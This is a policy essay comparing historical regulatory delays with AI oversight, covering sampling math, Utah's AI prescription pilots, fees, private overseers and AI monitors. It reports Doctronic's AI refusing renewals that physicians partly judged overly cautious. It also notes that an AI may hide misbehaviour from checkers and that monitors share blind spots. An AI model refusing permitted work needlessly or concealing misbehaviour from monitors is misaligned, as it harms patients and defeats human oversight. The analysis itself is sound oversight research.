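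A 2016 rule required companies to get the FDA's authorisation before selling a new e-cigarette, much as they would for a new medicine. But thousands of products were already on sale, and the FDA let them stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. In 2017 it postponed the application deadline to 2022. Health groups sued, and in July 2019 a federal court ordered the agency to require applications, according to HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration Needs To Improve the Premarket Tobacco Application*. That year, 27.5% of high-school students were using e-cigarettes.

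The new deadline, in September 2020, brought in applications for millions of products. Each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product, and one company applied for more than 17 million. The table adds up the yearly counts in FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026). The agency considers those counts accurate to within about 10%.

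| Stage, October 2019 to September 2024 | E-cigarette products |
|---|---|
| Companies applied for | 26.6 million |
| FDA refused to accept the application | 19.6 million |
| FDA accepted it but found too little in it to review | 5.2 million |
| FDA denied authorisation | 1.3 million |
| FDA authorised | 34 |

The FDA therefore rejected about 93% of the products without a scientific review. In March 2023 it announced that it had decided on more than 99% of nearly 26 million products, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA* (2023). That figure is a poor measure of the agency's capacity, because a single refusal could cover millions of flavours that hardly anyone was buying. Reviews of popular brands took much longer. The average review between 2018 and 2025 took 507 days, although the law allows 180, according to GAO figures cited in Burr's *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking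 them* (2026).

Sellers of e-cigarettes didn't wait for the FDA to authorise them. GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) counts more than 6,000 types on the American market in March 2026, of which the FDA had authorised 39. The agency authorised four more in May. Burr, a former senator who chairs a coalition that wants faster authorisation, cites an estimate that 86% of US e-cigarettes are illicit. According to GAO, a federal task force seized three million e-cigarettes in one operation in 2024 and more than two million in another in 2025, but a maker of disposable e-cigarettes can quickly bring out a new brand.

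Koplow (2026), in *CTP Acting Director Statement*, reports that the FDA cut its application backlog by about 70% in 2025, though almost 132,000 applications were still pending at year's end. The agency has also begun to allow some leeway for products it is still reviewing, according to the Tax Foundation. This leaves officials with fewer products to pursue but doesn't make any of them safer. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids accuses the agency of having "caved to political pressure".

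The FDA has collected more than $10 billion in fees from the tobacco industry, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. But Congress designed those fees for cigarettes and other traditional products. It also fixed the yearly total, which has stayed at $712 million since 2019, while drug review fees rise and fall partly with the number of applications.

Teenage vaping fell to 7.1% of high-school students in 2025, even though most of the market remains illegal. It is hard to say how much the FDA contributed, because several other things happened at about the same time, including a rise in the legal age for buying tobacco, an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping and school closures during the pandemic.

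### Social media

About half of American adults used a social network by 2011. Older laws protected the companies from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Congress passed the American version, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, in 1996, before Facebook existed. No regulator was responsible for checking the platforms' design. Marchant and others expect liability to discipline companies when regulators are slow, but it hardly applied here, because people who thought a platform had harmed them had little chance in court.

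The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell helped lead Britain to regulate online platforms. She took her own life in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm online. The government proposed a regulator in 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The communications regulator, Ofcom, then had to write codes of practice, so it could not enforce the first safety duties until March 2025. The EU moved somewhat faster. It proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, applied it to the largest platforms from August 2023 and imposed the first fine, on X, in December 2025.

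The US Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Lawyers took another route by suing over the platforms' design, which Section 230 doesn't clearly protect, rather than over users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed, contesting the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. YouTube appealed a few days later.

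Six million dollars is trivial for companies of this size, but the same award in each of the roughly 2,000 pending lawsuits would total $12 billion. McGregor sees the verdict as part of a wider shift in which courts treat software as a product that can be defective, like a car with bad brakes. But a jury decides one plaintiff's case years after the injury, and it can't inspect future versions of the feed.

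Harm from social media is also harder to establish than harm from an exploding boiler. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has worsened teenagers' mental health, because nearly all teenagers use it and much else in their lives changed during the same years. The companies hold the best data, and for most of the period nobody outside them could require them to share it. EU law now gives approved researchers a right to some of it.

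### Financial auditing

After the 1929 crash, Congress required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent accountants check their accounts. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the markets. Each company paid its own auditor, as AI developers do today. The accounting profession wrote the auditing standards, and large accounting firms reviewed one another's work.

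Auditors became less independent as their firms sold more services other than audits. Consulting and similar services grew from 13% of the largest accounting firms' revenue in 1981 to about half in 1999. An auditor who refused to approve a client's accounts could lose a consulting contract worth more than the audit. In 2000 the SEC proposed to bar auditors from selling many of these services to the companies they audited. After the firms and dozens of members of Congress objected, the SEC adopted a weaker rule that mostly required companies to disclose the fees.

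Those disclosures showed that in 2000 the energy company Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, and Andersen had approved the accounts. The telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, filed for bankruptcy the following July. Nine days later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

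The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for most of its budget. The act also banned audit firms from doing most kinds of consulting for their audit clients, and it required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

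Some of the best evidence that inspections help comes from abroad. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need auditors registered with the board, but for years China and several European countries didn't let the board's inspectors in. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that admitted the inspectors with those in countries that didn't, and found that auditors who could expect an inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and doubts about its survival. These countries differ in other ways too, but the comparison is closer to like-for-like than most.

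American inspectors nevertheless found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the share for all audits is probably lower. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate.

### Delegated aircraft certification

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. For decades it has let engineers at the manufacturers approve much of the work on its behalf. At first the FAA chose these engineers, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

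Boeing's 737 MAX needed new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down if the aircraft climbed too steeply. The software relied on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during test flights in 2016, but FAA engineers assessing the aircraft didn't know about the change. By late 2016 the FAA had given Boeing's own certification unit 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the MAX met FAA safety rules. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the unit's engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

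On 5 October 2018 President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more. On 29 October a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

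A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the engineers who act for it and allows civil penalties for managers who interfere with them. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of that task to Boeing in September 2025, less than two years after a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, because American airlines had their safest years while manufacturers did much of their own certification, and European regulators delegate too. The problem was that the FAA delegated so much that it lost track of what it needed to check. The long run of safe years may have contributed, because with so few crashes it was harder to argue for keeping more of the work inside the FAA.

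### Nine delays compared

In the table, an authority counts as effective from the year it had the legal power and staff to stop unsafe products or practices and began using them regularly. For the two gaps that reopened, the count runs from when the old checks weakened to when Congress repaired them.

| Case | Mass use (or weakening) | First dedicated authority | First effective one (or repair) | Years between | Trigger | Source of funds | Result |
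|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | About 1825 | 1838 | 1852 | 27 | Explosions | Taxes and owners' fees | Far fewer explosions |
| Cars | About 1920 | 1966 | 1968 | 48 | Rising deaths and Nader's book | Taxes | Safer cars, but the agency's share is disputed |
| Airlines | About 1929 | 1926 | 1926 | None | Fear of flying | Taxes | Very few fatal crashes |
| Medicines | About 1900 | 1906 | 1938 | 38 | Poisonous elixir | Taxes, plus company fees since 1992 | Thalidomide mostly kept out |
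| Chemicals | About 1950 | 1976 | Not yet | Over 75 | Public concern about pollution | Taxes, plus fees that can lapse | Five rules since 2016 reform |
| E-cigarettes | About 2014 | 2016 | Not yet | Over 12 | Teenage use and a court order | Capped fees on older tobacco products | Less teenage use, mostly illegal market |
| Social media (EU and UK) | About 2010 | 2023 | 2025 at the earliest | At least 15 | Harm to children and illegal content | Largely fees on platforms | Too early to tell |
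| Auditing | About 1990 | 1934 | 2002 | 12 | Enron and WorldCom | Fees, mostly on listed companies | Regular inspections, many faults |
| Aircraft certification | 2009 | 1926 | 2020 | 11 | Two MAX crashes | Taxes | Delegation under tighter rules |

Repairing oversight took 11 years in one case and 12 in the other, less time than it took to establish oversight in any of the three cases where that eventually happened. Congress could add powers and duties to institutions that already had offices, inspectors and a legal basis. This is modest evidence that existing regulators will cope with AI, at least in fields where they are strong.

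### What the closed gaps had in common

Most of the gaps in oversight that closed did so after visible harm. People on the riverbank could see a boiler explode, and doctors could trace the poisonous elixir to one factory. A cancer that appears 20 years after exposure to a chemical is much harder to trace. But visible harm wasn't enough on its own. Cars killed more than 20,000 Americans a year for four decades before Congress created a safety agency, perhaps because people blamed the drivers.

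Oversight was also easier when regulators could find the producer. A seller of disposable e-cigarettes can avoid them by changing its name and shipping from another port, which Boeing can't do with the 737 MAX. But chemical companies are also easy to find, and oversight of chemicals still didn't catch up.

Test results stay useful for longer when a design is stable. A boiler's pressure test remained informative for months, and a pill approved this year should be the same next year, but a social media feed can change overnight. Stability isn't sufficient for oversight, though, since chemicals are also stable and their oversight still stayed behind.

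Secure funding mattered most where an agency's workload was growing. The FDA reviewed drugs faster after Congress tied fees to applications and protected the agency's tax funding, whereas the EPA could lose its fees within days. The FDA's tobacco centre had secure funding, but its budget didn't grow with its workload.

Whether the company or the regulator has to act first may matter more than any of these. A company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so delay hurts the company and it presses for a faster review. The manufacturer of an existing chemical benefits from delay because it can keep selling the chemical until the EPA proves a danger. E-cigarettes were formally subject to the stricter rule of approval before sale, but the rule arrived when they were already in the shops, so their sellers benefited from delay too. Oversight that starts after a product is in mass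 use also begins with a backlog. The FDA's review of medicines already on sale in 1962 was still unfinished two decades later.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Nine cases aren't enough to separate the effects of five conditions, many of which occur together. The sample is also biased, and a different nine might show a different pattern. People write histories of technologies that caused scandals, so the sample leaves out technologies that needed little oversight and those, such as nuclear power, that governments controlled from the beginning. All but one of the cases are American.

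The dates are debatable too. Americans were already buying patent medicines in large quantities by 1865, and the FDA couldn't demand proof that a drug worked until 1962. Using those dates increases the delay for medicines from 38 years to 97. For chemicals, someone who counts the first restrictions as effective oversight could say that oversight caught up decades ago. The table can support a claim that delays often last decades, but not an estimate of the average delay.

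By this measure, oversight of AI isn't late. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and airlines, which were regulated before mass use, are the only case in the table where a first-time gap closed within four years of it. But years may be the wrong unit, because generative AI reached more than half of adults in three years, while cars took decades to reach most American households. Far more people are therefore exposed to AI than were exposed to cars at the same point in their history.

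AI also changes faster than anything in the table except perhaps social media, and it has many more uses. No single inspector could understand every job that people now give to one general-purpose model, whereas a steamboat inspector only had to understand steamboats. Oversight of AI may therefore catch up at different times for different uses, depending on how visible the harms are and how easily regulators can find the people responsible.

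Driverless taxis and hiring software already fit this pattern. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about six metres along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California had issued Cruise's permits, so it knew whom to hold responsible, and it suspended the permits 22 days later. When software rejects a job applicant, the applicant usually sees only a polite email, which helps explain why New York City's regulator received so few complaints about such software.

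## Whether oversight can grow as fast as use

If every AI system needs its own check, inspectors can keep up only if the number of checks they complete grows as fast as the number of systems. Few inspection agencies can grow that fast for long. But food inspectors open only a sample of tins, and AI inspectors can similarly estimate how often a system fails from a random sample of its decisions.

### What a random sample can show

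Suppose software decides benefit claims and an inspector re-examines n of its decisions, chosen at random. If the software gets a share p of all its decisions wrong, the chance that the inspector finds no mistakes is

(1 − p)^n.

The inspector finds the highest failure rate that fits a clean sample reasonably well by setting this chance at 5% and solving for p. The answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the software fails in fewer than about 1% of cases. One mistake among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

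The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula. A sample of 300 with no errors gives practically the same limit for software that handles ten thousand claims a year and software that handles ten million, so checking doesn't have to grow as fast as use.

The number of people harmed does grow, however, because a failure rate of 1% means 100 wrong decisions in the smaller system and 100,000 in the larger one. A government that would accept only 100 wrong decisions from the larger system would have to show that the system fails less than once in 100,000 cases, which takes 300,000 checks that find no failures. The number of checks needed stays small only if people tolerate a fixed rate of failure rather than a fixed number of failures.

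### Where sampling breaks down

Rare catastrophes are the clearest problem. To show that an AI agent causes a disaster less than once in a million uses, inspectors would need three million cases without one, and a single failure among them could be the disaster they wanted to prevent. It makes more sense to limit what the agent can do, or to test it in simulated dangerous situations.

A sample also describes only the version of the model that produced it. If the developer updates the model every month, an inspector who draws a new sample each time needs 3,600 checks a year instead of 300, even if nobody new uses the system.

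A low average failure rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 15 of the 300 claims came from people over 80 and all 15 were correct, the software could still be wrong for up to 18% of people that age. Utah reduced this problem in its pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Originally the pilot could leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now has to reach 250 separately. The number of checks therefore depends on the number of medication groups and hardly at all on the number of patients.

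The rule of three also assumes that the inspector recognises every mistake. If the inspector notices only half of them, 300 clean cases put the upper bound on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. A larger sample won't help detect mistakes that nobody can recognise. Amin and colleagues cite research in which reviewers of fluent AI output grew tired and began to approve it without much thought. A clean sample may therefore mean that the system is good or that the inspector has stopped paying attention. A supervisor can check by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the inspector catches.

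### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI diagnoses acne in adults and issues new prescriptions. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments from a short list.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)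 instead describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last.

The table shows what these reviews could detect if each patient received one prescription and the physicians recognised every serious error. The last row assumes 2,000 prescriptions a month.

| Reviews | Number reviewed | Highest error rate consistent with a clean result | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 1,000 prescriptions has a serious error |
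|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% | 90% |
| Second stage, if it reaches 500 patients | 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| One month of the third stage | 200 | 1.5% | 82% |

The pilot can therefore quickly expose an AI that often makes serious mistakes, but it would probably miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000. The first stage also protects patients directly, because a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the third stage, about 90% of prescriptions reach a physician only if something goes wrong or the patient asks for one.

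To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. An AI that just passes, with five disagreements in the first 100 cases, could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Many disagreements would be harmless, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams. But physicians can also agree with the AI and be wrong. The American College of Physicians similarly objected to the Doctronic pilot, arguing that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe.

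The approval rate in Doctronic's early results depended on the review method. Physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals its AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share approved by at least one physician was 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because it didn't cover renewals that the first physician had already approved.

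Nolla's AI also has to turn away certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant, and the state requires that it miss none of them before the pilot advances. If five of the first 500 patients are pregnant and the AI stops all five, it could still miss up to 45% of pregnant patients in the long run. An auditor can estimate the miss rate more precisely by submitting several hundred invented patients. The state says that outside auditors will stress-test the AI's safeguards, which could include tests like this. Neither physician review nor invented patients would help if a real patient doesn't mention her pregnancy, since the reviewing physicians depend on much the same information as the AI.

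Reviewing 10% of prescriptions makes physicians' work grow in proportion to use, although estimating the error rate doesn't require this. At 500 prescriptions a month, they would review 50, and finding no errors would show only that the error rate was probably below about 6%. At a million a month, they would review 100,000. The state would learn more about a small pilot from a fixed sample of 300, which would also take far less work in a national programme. However, a very large sample would let physicians examine small groups of patients separately.

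Patients are another check, because they will usually notice if a cream burns their skin. Nolla has to report severe adverse events to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Sampling matters most for mistakes that patients don't notice, such as a skin cancer the AI takes for a pimple.

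### Fees that rise with use

Reviewing even a small sample requires paid reviewers. Fees from drug companies helped the FDA review medicines faster, and governments could similarly charge AI companies based on how many people use their products. An overseer's budget would then grow with use, without a new vote each year.

The EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. It divides that cost largely according to their number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit. Companies that make a loss therefore pay nothing, so the same rule would exempt any AI developer that is still losing money. A cap based on revenue would avoid this.

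The main danger is that a regulator may try to please the companies that fund it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American bank could change its federal regulator by changing its type of charter, and the new regulator then collected its fees. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, and Congress abolished that office after the crisis. Much of the harm came from letting banks choose their regulator, so a compulsory fee paid to a single authority would be safer.

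Fees also make launching a product more expensive, which is hardest on small developers. But a faster review may be worth more than the fee to a company that is losing sales while it waits for approval. As the EU's AI Office has found, an authority needs more than money to recruit reviewers. It must also be able to offer competitive salaries and hire quickly.

### Licensed private overseers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private firms to regulate AI. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of wrong decisions, and each AI company would have to hire a licensed overseer. Private firms can recruit engineers faster than a ministry, and they could compete to find cheaper ways to check AI systems. Utah is taking a small step in this direction by having evaluators approved by its AI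 office help vet future proposals.

Europe's experience with medical devices shows how this can fail. Manufacturers there choose and pay the private certifiers that approve many devices. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The certifier generally announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

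A government can guard against lenient overseers by repeating some of their work, which the White House Accord doesn't provide for. If it re-examines 300 randomly chosen systems that an overseer has passed and finds no serious fault, then probably fewer than about 1% of the systems that overseer passes have one. Checking ten overseers this way would take 3,000 re-examinations, whether they supervised ten thousand systems or a million. The government would still need skilled inspectors and the willingness to revoke licences, but it would need far fewer inspectors than if it checked every system itself.

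Stricter supervision of the overseers can also delay useful products. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules and required unannounced visits. Fewer certifiers qualified, certification often took more than a year, and the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep existing devices available to patients.

### AI tools that do part of the checking

AI could do some of the checking. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can be monitored continuously, which would be impractical with human workers and unacceptable to them. A monitoring model could read everything an agent does and pass suspicious actions to a person. If an agent takes a million actions a month and the monitor flags 1% of them, people would have to review 10,000. They would also need to check a random sample of the other 990,000 to find out what the monitor misses.

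In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose software that would sit between a company's AI and its data. It would take less than a tenth of a second to allow an action, change it, block it or hold it for a person to review. They argue that human reviewers are too slow for some threats, citing a cyberattack in which the intruder moved from one machine to another in 27 seconds. Nobody has yet tested their design in practice.

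AI could also write mathematical proofs about software, such as a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI's judgement. Experts have needed years to write such proofs by hand. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Unlike a sample, a proof covers every input, even one that turns up once in a billion cases. But it covers only the property that someone has written down, and nobody can define a good medical diagnosis or a fair hiring decision as exactly as engineers can define a memory error.

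It is harder to know how far to trust AI on questions that require judgement. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Those predictions could be checked against the actual scores. Safety is harder to measure, partly because an AI system may try to hide its misbehaviour, so an AI checker could misjudge a system's safety without anyone finding out.

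An AI checker may also have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same faults. Organisations can measure this overlap by planting known faults, as they can with human reviewers, but only for kinds of fault they have thought of.

Cautious tools cause delays too. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, and physicians judged up to 31% of these refusals overly cautious, so as many as 9% of all patients may have waited for a physician unnecessarily. The company can adjust the AI to approve more renewals, but the AI would then probably also approve more that it shouldn't.

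### Releasing AI in stages

In a staged release, the number of users can't grow until the developer has passed the checks for the previous stage. The other three approaches instead try to make oversight keep up with use. Utah's pilots use staged release. An AI that misses a target stays at its current stage, however much time has passed.

Utah sets different targets for different companies. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion Health's AI must agree with clinicians in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and 99% of the next 1,000. Nolla's target is only 95%, although its AI starts new treatments. The lower target is defensible if a poorly chosen acne cream does less harm than a wrongly renewed psychiatric drug.

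A staged rollout limits use only if someone is prepared to refuse the next stage. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot and said it had learned of the pilot only after it was running. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the company had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving on. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the state had not rushed it.

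The strongest argument against staged release is that people suffer while they wait. New patients in large American cities wait an average of about 26 days to see a physician, according to survey data that Doctronic cites and Medical Economics (2026) reports. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medication as prescribed, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. The company has an interest in these figures, and its AI can't help patients who can't afford their drugs. Even so, delay can be dangerous for patients renewing blood pressure medicine, though it rarely is for those seeking acne treatment.

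Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the checks might find. Suppose a tool would save ten lives a month but has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault that would kill 500 people before anyone noticed. During a three-month check, 30 people would die whom the tool would have saved. If the check is sure to find the fault, it would prevent 50 deaths on average, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance of a fault is only 5%, the check would prevent 25 deaths on average, and the delay would do more harm than good. Releasing the tool in stages improves this trade-off because some patients get it immediately and a fault can harm only a few hundred people before reviewers have a chance to find it.

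Staged release also works only where somebody controls access. Millions of people can already ask a general-purpose chatbot about their acne, and a developer can't limit how many people use a model that anyone can download. Governments can still control particular actions. For example, a chatbot can't issue a valid prescription in Utah without the state's permission. Even that permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can't waive federal law and asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

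Staged release still needs more reviewers as the number of AI products grows. Nolla's first stage takes 200 physician reviews, two for each of 100 patients, and that number would stay the same even if millions of people later used the app. But a hundred such products would need 20,000 reviews before all of them could issue prescriptions on their own, and each might need more after a major update.
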